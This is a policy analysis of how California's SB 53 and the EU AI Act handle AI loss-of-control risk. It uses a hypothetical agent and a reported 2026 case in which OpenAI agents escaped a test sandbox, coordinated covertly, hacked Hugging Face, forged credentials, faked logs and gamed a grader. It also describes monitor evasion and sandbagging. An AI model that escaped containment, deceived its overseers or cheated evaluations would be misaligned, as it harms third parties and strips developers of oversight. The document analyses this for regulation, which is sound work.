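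An agent can also escape its user's control by following its developer's rules. In a hypothetical case, the operator of a chemical plant orders an agent to open a valve, the agent refuses because of a safety rule its developer built in, and an explosion destroys $1.5 billion of equipment. A court might hold that an open refusal is not "evading", but a developer that sells agents to chemical plants would be wise to plan for such a case anyway.

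### The clause on cyberattacks and serious crimes

The clause before this one covers a model's conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The conduct must be either a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The clause on crimes and the clause on evading control both apply when a model evades its developer's monitoring and steals $1.2 billion. If a user tells Heron to attack a bank and then goes to bed, only the clause on crimes clearly applies, because nobody is supervising the attack but Heron is doing what its user asked. If an agent keeps a furnace running after its operator orders it to stop, and the plant burns down, only the clause on evading control is likely to apply, because the list of crimes does not include arson or other property damage.

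A cyberattack that a person supervises closely is outside the clause on crimes, even if a model does most of the work. It can then be a catastrophic risk only under the control-evasion clause, which covers a model evading the control of its "developer or user". The attack on the hospital network could qualify if a model that a user has persuaded to ignore its safeguards is evading its developer's control, even while it obeys the user. If not, the definition omits one of the more obvious ways to misuse a capable model. The Legislature's findings mention AI-enabled hacking without limiting it to unsupervised attacks, which is a reason to read the control-evasion clause broadly. But it would be strange for lawmakers to limit the clause on crimes so carefully and then undo that limit in the next clause.

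### What the act excludes

SB 53 excludes risks from information that a model outputs if that information is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion mainly affects weapons risks, since a model that evades control causes harm more through its actions than through the information it reveals.

SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the armed forces lawfully used Heron to damage an enemy's network, the damage would not count. Whether the exclusion would still apply if Heron escaped the military's control during that operation is less clear, because the operation would be lawful but nobody in government would have chosen what Heron did next.

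The last exclusion in the definition covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Agents routinely act through other software, so developers may rely on this exclusion often. If staff order Heron to stop but a faulty scheduling program keeps restarting it, the exclusion probably applies, because the scheduler caused the restarts. It would not apply if Heron had changed the scheduler's settings.

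A separate provision, section 22757.16, excludes lost equity value from property losses. If an attack costs a company $200 million in repairs and its shares lose $5 billion in value, only the $200 million counts. Without this rule, a fall in share price after an ordinary security breach could count as a billion-dollar loss. "Property" includes intangible property, so stolen trade secrets count, though they may be hard to value.

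### What developers must do about the risk

A large developer's safety framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds and safeguards the developer chooses and its use of outside assessors.

In tests, Heron switched off its monitoring in three of 200 trials, or 1.5%. Its developer can release it without extra safeguards if the developer's framework requires them at 5%, but the same release breaks the law if the framework requires them at 1%. The developer can also raise the threshold from 1% to 5%, provided that it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

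SB 53 requires a developer to describe its safeguards and then comply with that description, but a developer that promises little takes on few obligations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) slightly overstates the problem when it objects that the act does not require developers to mitigate catastrophic risk in any way. The act also doesn't specify how much detail a framework needs. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, list this among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

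The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight mechanisms. This is the planning duty closest to loss of control, and it would apply to Heron while the model was helping to train its successor. The company must explain how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" in-house, but the act doesn't define "extensively".

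The public learns more about a model if its developer releases it. With each new release, a large developer must publish summaries that cover the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why. The developer sends its periodic summaries on internal use only to OES, and these are exempt from California's public records law. If a company used Heron for a year without releasing it, the public might never see an assessment of whether Heron could evade control.

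In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). The existing planning duties cover internal use, but they let developers choose what monitoring to do.

SB 53 bans every frontier developer, including those too small to need a framework, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Heron's developer announced that Heron could not evade its monitoring, the three failed trials would show that the statement was false. Saying that a catastrophe was very unlikely would be legally safer, because the act exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable under the circumstances. Vague definitions make this exemption easier to meet, since more than one view of the risk can be reasonable.

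The definition also affects which employees the act protects when they report a danger. It protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who discovers that Heron has been disabling its monitoring might struggle to show such a danger. If the company had broken a promise in its framework, that would be easier to show.

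### Is the clause too vague?

The trade group Chamber of Progress called evasion of human control a "highly abstract" risk in a letter opposing the bill. It argued that, without clear technical criteria, companies could face liability for what a model might do instead of what it had done. The letter appears in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a floor analysis of the bill's 2 September text, though parts of the letter seem to address an earlier draft.

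The group was right that the clause lacks technical criteria, but it overstated the threat of liability. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that the bill, unlike SB 1047, did not make developers liable for harm their models cause. The enacted law doesn't either, although it leaves other laws in place. Developers also write the criteria for their own frameworks, so they can remove much of the uncertainty themselves.

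Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* is more favourable, arguing that the catastrophic-risk standard creates a duty of care that "regulators and courts can evaluate". Courts can count injuries and add up losses, but they would have more trouble deciding what counts as "evading the control". "Duty of care" is also too strong a description of the act. In the findings, the legislature expresses the hope that developers will take due care, but the act requires them to plan, disclose, report and tell the truth.

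### How the definition changed during 2025

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill. An early version, in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), would have protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, but did not require safety frameworks or release reports. It used the term "critical risk" to determine which employee warnings it would protect. The definition of "critical risk" was the same in April, when the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysed the bill.

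In July, Senator Wiener turned the bill into a transparency measure based on the recommendations of the governor's working group, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A set of duties for developers then depended on the definition, and lawmakers rewrote most of it.

| | March 2025 | July 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
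| Harm that counts together | No limit to one incident | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "Single incident" |
| Cyberattacks | Any | Any that a model conducts or assists | Only those without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Most serious offences, with "limited human intervention" | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies, with "limited human intervention" | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, without meaningful human oversight |
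| Control | Evading the control of "its developer or user" | Ability to evade the control of "its large developer or user" | Evading the control of "its frontier developer or user" |

The control-evasion clause hardly changed between the first and last versions of SB 53. Lawmakers narrowed the wording on cyberattacks and crimes, but they kept "evade", "control" and "or user" and never defined them. Lawmakers may have thought the words were clear enough, or the clause may have attracted less lobbying.

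The threshold for deaths and injuries fell from 100 to 50 by 2 September, which broadened the definition, but other changes narrowed it. Under the July wording, three thefts of $400 million each could have counted together if they were part of one scheme. The Legislature has since removed "scheme, or course of conduct", so developers now have a good argument that linked incidents should be counted separately.

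Lawmakers also weakened the duties most directly about control. The July bill required developers to describe how they tested for models evading control and to publish their assessments of internal-use risks. The enacted text doesn't mention evasion tests, and it requires developers only to send confidential summaries of the internal-use assessments to OES. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a second analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the change to confidential summaries among several that lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns.

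The bill also lost a requirement, which Wiener had agreed to in July, that developers publicly disclose whether they could fully shut down a model under their control. It would not have required them to have that ability. The floor analysis of the 2 September text still included the requirement, but the 5 September version and the enacted law omit it.

The Assembly committee held its September hearing because of the extensive floor amendments and gave two witnesses on each side two minutes apiece, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). In *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, the San Francisco Public Press reports that it asked Wiener to explain the late amendments and he said he could not recall the details.

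## The Hugging Face intrusion as a test of the reporting rules

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, without being told to, had left a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, the online library of open models. OpenAI reported the intrusion to the EU's AI Office, but California concluded that SB 53 did not require a report.

### What happened and who noticed

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. It ran copies of the models in isolated environments without internet access, as agents that work through a task on their own.

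According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents in the intrusion ran on a research model that the company never intended to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The trouble had begun two months earlier, during training, when agents that should have worked separately started leaving notes for one another on a shared internal server.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people knew |
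|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet during training | An internal OpenAI team saw some of both |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the shared server, which went down | Security staff opened an incident and rebuilt the server, but did not grasp the wider problem |
| From 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests |
| From 10 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July |
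| 13–19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate |

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. In its first public announcement the next day, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the activity on its own network, but Hugging Face had caught the intruders days earlier, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out.

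About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers in search of answers to the test, and obtained credentials and some private data. Most of them already had the right answer, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed that against reaching the solution.

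### SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident

Under SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, a developer must report an event to OES only if it is one of four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Did the intrusion qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No |
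| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |

The first kind of incident concerns model weights and requires an injury. OpenAI has not disclosed any theft of its own weights. Since nobody was hurt, this part of the definition would not have applied even if the agents had posted the weights of OpenAI's best model online.

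The second kind requires an actual catastrophe. The intrusion matches the conduct SB 53 describes because it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But nothing OpenAI or Hugging Face has disclosed comes near the act's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer might have to report a smaller harm if "materialization" could be partial, but that reading is strained.

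The third kind is closest to the Code's idea of loss of control. If SB 53 uses the phrase in a similar sense, the intrusion arguably qualifies. For eleven days, agents did things that nobody at OpenAI had directed, and they got around the rebuilt server almost at once. However, OpenAI stopped the test runs once it understood what was happening. California never had to decide whether this was a loss of control, because SB 53 also requires the loss of control to cause death or bodily injury.

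A single injury is enough to require a report. If an agent escaped its developer's control and made a warehouse robot break a worker's wrist, the developer would have to report it. The developer would not have to report an escaped agent that only emptied the accounts of a small bank, unless the fourth kind of incident applied.

*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that the injury condition was added to the bill late. In a 2025 press release, Senator Scott Wiener had given "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report within 15 days. Anyone relying on that description would have expected the Hugging Face intrusion to qualify as both.

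New York's bill, by contrast, covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Its author's office told the San Francisco Public Press that these could include events that had not yet led to harm.

### Could the fourth kind have applied?

The fourth kind is the only one that doesn't require harm. The agents clearly subverted OpenAI's controls, since they escaped an environment OpenAI had built to contain them. It is less clear whether the incident met the other conditions.

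There is some evidence of deception. An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. The agents also forged administrator credentials. OpenAI could argue that a forged credential deceives a computer, not the developer. Faked logs are harder to explain away, because staff rely on logs to find out what a model has done. They fit the act's description if the agents meant to hide activity from OpenAI's security team, but not if they were only cheating to satisfy the test's automatic grader.

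SB 53 excludes evaluations only from the fourth kind of reportable incident, and only if the evaluation is "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. Some press coverage described a broader exclusion. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described all reportable incidents as happening outside an evaluation. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to elicit hacking of a specified target, so any deception of OpenAI during the test would not be behavior the test was designed to elicit. Some of the earlier activity took place in training, outside any evaluation.

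The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI itself made much of the argument for this when it described the incident as a "warning shot" and as evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. An agent that breaks into dozens of servers to cheat in a test could plausibly do so where more is at stake, such as in a hospital. But the agents were trying to get test answers, which is far less serious than causing 50 serious injuries.

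The act also doesn't specify the baseline for judging whether the risk increased. The risk was plainly higher than OpenAI believed in early July, but the actual risk may not have changed since then, because the intrusion may only have revealed an existing danger. OpenAI's earlier belief makes more sense as the baseline for a reporting rule, since the state wants to hear about anything that changes its assessment of the danger. On that reading, the fourth kind probably did apply, provided that the agents faked their logs to hide from OpenAI, though a company lawyer could reasonably have advised otherwise.

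### What California said

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

That is correct for the three kinds that depend on harm but less convincing for the fourth, because an ordinary cybersecurity incident does not involve a model deceiving its own developer. The evidence of faked logs was also not yet public, since the hearing took place 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings.

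Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when the act passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The attorney general has since announced an investigation into the hack.

The public would have learned very little from a report to OES. Such a report needs only a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the event involved internal use. It is exempt from public records requests, and OES will anonymise its yearly summaries. People outside the company know about the message board and the missed warning in May because OpenAI chose to describe them and to let outside investigators in. Under OpenAI's terms, the investigators could study only 18 days of activity, starting in late June,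 and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

### The EU's definition and deadlines

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
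- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is broader than SB 53's list because it has no billion-dollar threshold, and "indirectly" allows for a long chain of causes. But the Act's list does not mention hacking. A break-in at a company counts only if it leads to one of the four results, and the Hugging Face case is debatable on each. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face contained the damage. If the private data included personal details of people in the EU, the third item might apply. The Act doesn't define "property", so it is unclear whether a compromised server counts as serious harm to property.

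The Code fills the gap by setting a separate reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. These expressly include cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration" of weights, meaning that somebody steals a model's weights or the model copies them out itself. The intrusion was a cyberattack by any ordinary standard, so a signatory such as OpenAI would have had trouble justifying not reporting it.

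A determined lawyer could still argue that, because the Code cannot create new obligations, its five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also meet the Act's definition. A signatory would then not have to report a model that copied itself to an outside server and sat idle. This reading would give the Code's mention of self-exfiltration little effect, and a signatory that relied on the reading would have to defend it to the AI Office.

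| Event | First report under the Code | Report under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | None, unless the event is also a critical safety incident |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration | 5 days | None, unless the event is also a critical safety incident |
| Death | 10 days | 15 days, if it is due to loss of control, a breach involving weights or a catastrophe |
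| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days for bodily injury due to loss of control or a breach involving weights; for property, only above $1 billion |
| Deception of the developer that meets the fourth kind | No separate deadline | 15 days |
| Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police |

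The Code's deadlines also apply when a signatory suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm. The signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after the resolution. In California, a developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to.

California's 24-hour deadline is the shortest in the table, but it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose Heron, the invented coding agent, escapes its developer's control and is about to open the gates of a dam. Nobody has been injured, so this is not yet a reportable loss of control. The developer must report it within 24 hours only if Heron's conduct fits the fourth kind of critical safety incident. Any sensible company would report it anyway, but the law does not reliably require a warning before someone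 is hurt, when it would help most.

Under both texts, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, so the Code's five days ended on 25 July. Had SB 53 applied, a report would have been due around 4 August. But if what the internal team saw in late May was already reportable, California's 15 days would have run out in mid-June. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board, and SB 53 doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. A developer that communicates poorly internally or monitors its models badly therefore gets more time to report. That is a perverse incentive, though neither text could sensibly require a company to report what it doesn't know.

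### Was it luck that the EU rules applied?

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the intrusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Lawfare, 2026) that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

Article 2(8) of the Act gives good grounds for their worry, because it excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. The model behind most of the intrusion was never going to be released. But GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had been by then, since OpenAI contrasted it with the "pre-release" model. Its agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, which gives the AI Office a much firmer basis for treating the event as an incident with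 a model on the market. If only the research model had taken part, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

A regulator could answer that argument by pointing out that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that arise during development, and that the Code's reporting commitment covers a model's whole life cycle. It could also say that the work stopped being internal testing when the agents entered another company's servers. These are reasonable points, but no court has ruled on them, and the exclusion is in the Act itself, which prevails over the Code.

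It was also partly luck that the harm from the Hugging Face intrusion was serious enough to leave OpenAI little choice about reporting it. In a smaller incident in May, according to independent researchers, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company filed no formal report, and suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

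Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident to the EU. In that incident, agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a named Commission spokesperson as confirming a report, but Euractiv wrote eleven days later that none had been filed. Even if The Next Web is right, it is unclear how long after the spring takeover the report arrived, because the spokesperson would not disclose the date.

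Bastians and Herbosch therefore seem right about the law, and OpenAI's conduct gives them some support. But the AI Office may read its powers more broadly. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The request to Anthropic concerned a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

California's SB 53 is better than the EU rules in one respect, because it covers models that are never released outside the company. Its reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. If an internal model broke into a power company, SB 53 would clearly apply to the model, but it would be unclear whether the harm was severe enough, or of the right kind, to make the incident reportable.

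### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The signs at OpenAI in May and June were near misses because agents had escaped their restrictions but had not yet broken into Hugging Face. Neither text requires developers to report near misses as such. SB 53's fourth kind of critical safety incident includes near misses only if they involve deception and demonstrate a higher catastrophic risk.

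Under the Code, providers have to report near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists what such a report should contain, including patterns from monitoring that may be connected to the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". The AI Office might therefore learn about the May message board through a report on the agents' July hack of Hugging Face. If the hack had failed, the Code would not clearly have required anyone to mention it.

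Other industries deliberately collect reports of near misses. American pilots can report theirs in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them, so they have less reason to fear punishment. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries to draw lessons for AI, and discusses how voluntary reporting can work alongside thresholds that make reporting compulsory. SB 53 has a limited voluntary channel, which encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the frontier, but not near misses involving the most capable models.

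An earlier report might not have prevented the intrusion. OES is an emergency-management office, and it is far from clear what its staff would have done in June with a note about agents leaving messages on a server. The stronger argument for an earlier report is that preparing it would have forced someone at OpenAI to connect the May sightings with the July outage.

### The case for a harm threshold

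There are good reasons not to require a report every time a model gets around a restriction. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day and agents try to bypass a restriction in one session out of 10,000. If every attempt were reportable, the developer would send 100 reports a day. Most would be about an agent that tried a blocked website and gave up, and OES would have to pick out any incident as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion.

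A harm threshold also makes the duty clearer. Staff can usually tell whether someone has been injured, but may argue for weeks about whether a model has "increased" a risk. A company that fears penalties for breaching a vague duty may report everything, or have lawyers review every strange log entry before engineers discuss it.

These arguments support having a threshold, but they don't show that it should be bodily injury. Software mostly damages other software, and a successful break-in at another company is nearly as easy to recognise as an injury. It is also much rarer than a blocked request. A rule that required reports of unauthorised access to anyone else's systems would have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion without producing 100 reports a day.

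### Proposals to amend SB 53

OpenAI's own proposal of 21 August is close to such a rule. The company, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. These incidents would include conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

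The existing act already covers some models in training, since a large model usually passes the compute threshold well before its training ends. The larger change would be the new description of a serious incident, which does not require injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

The Hugging Face intrusion clearly fits OpenAI's wording. The word "could" might also extend it to failed attempts, such as the alleged one at RubyGems. But the wording covers only incidents that involve a third party. That excludes the message board on OpenAI's own server, the faked logs and the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster. It probably also excludes the German wiki, unless the wiki held something confidential. The definition therefore covers the harm OpenAI's agents did to others but omits most of the earlier signs that OpenAI was losing control of them.

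*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the criticism that the proposal would burden competitors that can't afford such monitoring. OpenAI has acknowledged that its own new safeguards caused "great cost and delays". The concern is fair for start-ups, but the Legislature could address it by applying the monitoring duty only to developers above SB 53's existing $500 million revenue threshold.

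Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong, though he did not consider the work finished. By September he was arguing that SB 1047, his vetoed 2024 bill, would have covered the intrusion. He may well be right, because that bill's definition of an incident required neither deception nor injury. But California would still have had to show that the risk of critical harm had risen, and SB 53's fourth kind of incident presents much the same difficulty.

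Wiener's other main response was an open letter calling on AI companies to establish a safety pact, which he published with Alex Bores of New York and an Illinois legislator named Didech, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*. Bores and Didech wrote their own states' AI safety laws. Didech's law requires outside safety auditors, as SB 1047 would have, but SB 53 does not.

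The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reports that Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's seat in November, so he will not be in Sacramento to carry an amendment. Bauer-Kahan has taken up the subject in the Assembly. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that she promised a "comprehensive" package of bills as soon as lawmakers were back in session, speaking at an oversight hearing on SB 53 on 27 October. Anthropic had written to Governor Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks, a power that goes well beyond reporting.

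The Legislature's new two-year session opens on 7 December 2026. Until lawmakers pass a bill changing them, SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident remain as they were in July, and a repeat of the Hugging Face intrusion would be reportable in California only under the disputed fourth kind.

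## OpenAI's single framework for both laws

On 28 May 2026, six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both SB 53 and the Code. The document is the safety framework that OpenAI must follow in California, but in the EU it is only the public summary of a separate framework. If OpenAI left something out of the document, the AI Office may find it in the full EU version, but California can enforce only the published text.

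OpenAI also has an older policy, the Preparedness Framework. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older policy "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and said the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. OpenAI has kept rating its models under the older policy, which led to a dispute in September.

### The merged definition

OpenAI uses "systemic risk" to mean both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks. It defines loss of control by combining the Code's wording with two clauses of SB 53.

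| OpenAI's wording | Origin | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | The Code | Almost nothing |
| Evading the "controls" of a developer or user | SB 53's control-evasion clause | "Control" became "controls" |
| Autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | SB 53's clause on cyberattacks and crimes | Crimes became a form of loss of control, and "no meaningful human oversight" became "autonomous" |
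| More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident | SB 53's harm threshold | Serious injuries disappeared |

SB 53 refers to a model evading its developer's "control", and it is unclear whether defeating one safeguard counts if staff can still switch the model off. OpenAI uses the plural "controls", which usually means individual safeguards, so Heron, the invented coding agent, would fit OpenAI's wording as soon as it disabled a monitoring program. OpenAI may not have intended this.

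The crimes fit OpenAI's definition less well. OpenAI introduces them with "including", as if they were examples of people being unable to direct a model. That description suits a theft Heron commits on its own initiative better than an unsupervised theft that a user ordered. SB 53 covers the ordered theft under its separate clause on crimes. OpenAI's definition probably covers it too, since it lists theft explicitly, but it would count the theft as a loss of control even though nobody had lost control of the model.

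SB 53 puts unsupervised cyberattacks in the same clause as the crimes, but OpenAI moved them to its "cyber offense" category, which it describes mainly in terms of helping attackers. An agent that hacks a company without instructions, as OpenAI's did in July, could fall under either cyber offense or loss of control, so OpenAI would need to make sure that neither team left it to the other.

OpenAI's restatement of SB 53's harm threshold is narrower than the original. A failure that could seriously injure 60 people and kill none would exceed SB 53's threshold but not OpenAI's. The difference probably has little legal effect, because OpenAI gives its figure as an example of "severe harm" and says the term includes catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. The figure could still mislead an engineer who relies on it, and it would be a poor cut-off for the EU, where the law sets no minimum number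 of deaths.

The document's scope is a bigger concern. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", for risks from models getting around oversight. OpenAI doesn't specify which cases. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use in general, not just in some cases. It is hard to tell from the text whether the framework covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

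### The sources OpenAI left out

The section on risk tiers gives a second definition of loss of control, which omits the crimes but lists four sources of the risk: misalignment with human intent or values, self-improvement, deception and "autonomous self-improvement". Listing self-improvement twice looks like a drafting mistake. The last item may be a garbled version of the Code's entry on models that create or improve other AI models on their own.

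Four of the Code's eight sources are missing from the list: self-reasoning, self-replication, resistance to goal modification, and power-seeking. Some of them appear in the tiers instead. OpenAI mentions "situational awareness", which includes a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested and is close to self-reasoning. The highest tier also includes acquiring resources despite active countermeasures, which is a kind of power-seeking and might involve self-replication.

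Resistance to goal modification does not reappear in OpenAI's framework. This is the most serious omission, because the ability to modify a model is one of the three abilities that people can lose under the definition. Heron's tier would not change even if it kept its old aims through every attempt to retrain it. OpenAI could rely on the Code's loose "may emerge from" wording to justify the omission, but it would still need a reason to think that this source of risk doesn't apply to its models.

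### The three tiers

OpenAI's tiers for loss of control combine a model's autonomy with its ability to deceive people and avoid detection.

| Tier | Autonomy | Deception | Can monitoring detect evasion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but is not close to expert level | Only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting, such as underperforming when told to | Apparently yes |
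| 2 | Has roughly the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained work | Can plant subtle flaws in software that survive expert review | Not dependably, because the model can evade several methods, including monitoring of its reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Can carry out detailed plans and acquire resources without being noticed | No |

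Developers use other models to check a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers, for signs of misbehaviour. At Tier 1, Heron might write that it plans to disable a monitor, and staff would have a good chance of catching it. At Tier 2, it could disguise the plan or keep it out of its written reasoning. At Tier 3, a chain of thought with no signs of misbehaviour would be very weak evidence that Heron had done nothing wrong.

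The tiers describe what a model can do and leave out propensities, as the Code allows.

### Are the tiers measurable?

The Code requires measurable tiers, but none of OpenAI's three loss-of-control tiers contains a number. OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except for risks related to AI self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially.

Autonomy is the easiest part to measure. OpenAI could turn "reliably" and "complex" into a test like the one in METR's template framework, but it would have to choose the figures. The results can also be hard to interpret. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that METR did not consider its estimate of the model's autonomy robust. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies, and its score depended heavily on how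 METR counted this cheating.

Testers can also measure deception if they instruct a model to deceive. For example, they can tell it to hide a flaw in some code and count how often reviewers miss it. OpenAI already runs similar tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform without being caught by monitors built to detect this. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. To turn such results into a boundary for Tier 2, OpenAI would need to decide how often a model must succeed and against how many kinds of monitor.

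Tier 3 is harder to test because of how OpenAI worded it. A model reaches this tier if, among other things, monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". Ruling out evasion is a much stricter standard than reliably detecting it. Suppose Heron tries to evade control in one session out of 1,000, and a monitor catches 95% of its attempts. Over a million sessions, the monitor would miss 50 of Heron's 1,000 attempts. Most people would say this monitor reliably detects evasion, but it can't rule evasion out. Since no monitor is perfect, almost any model meets the condition on a literal reading, and its tier would then depend on its other abilities. OpenAI presumably meant to hold monitoring to a less strict standard.

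OpenAI says it sets performance levels in advance, compares test results with them, and then uses the results in a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Preset levels could make even vaguely worded tiers measurable, but the published framework doesn't include any for loss of control. The full version for the EU may be more precise. Judging by the published text alone, OpenAI could make the tests of autonomy and deception measurable by adding numbers, but it would need to rewrite Tier 3's condition on monitoring.

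### Which tier is Heron in?

Heron completes 60% of machine-learning projects that take a human expert eight hours. Suppose its developer adopts OpenAI's tiers and runs two more tests of 100 trials each. When told to plant a flaw in software, Heron gets it past expert reviewers 45 times. When told to evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, it succeeds 20 times.

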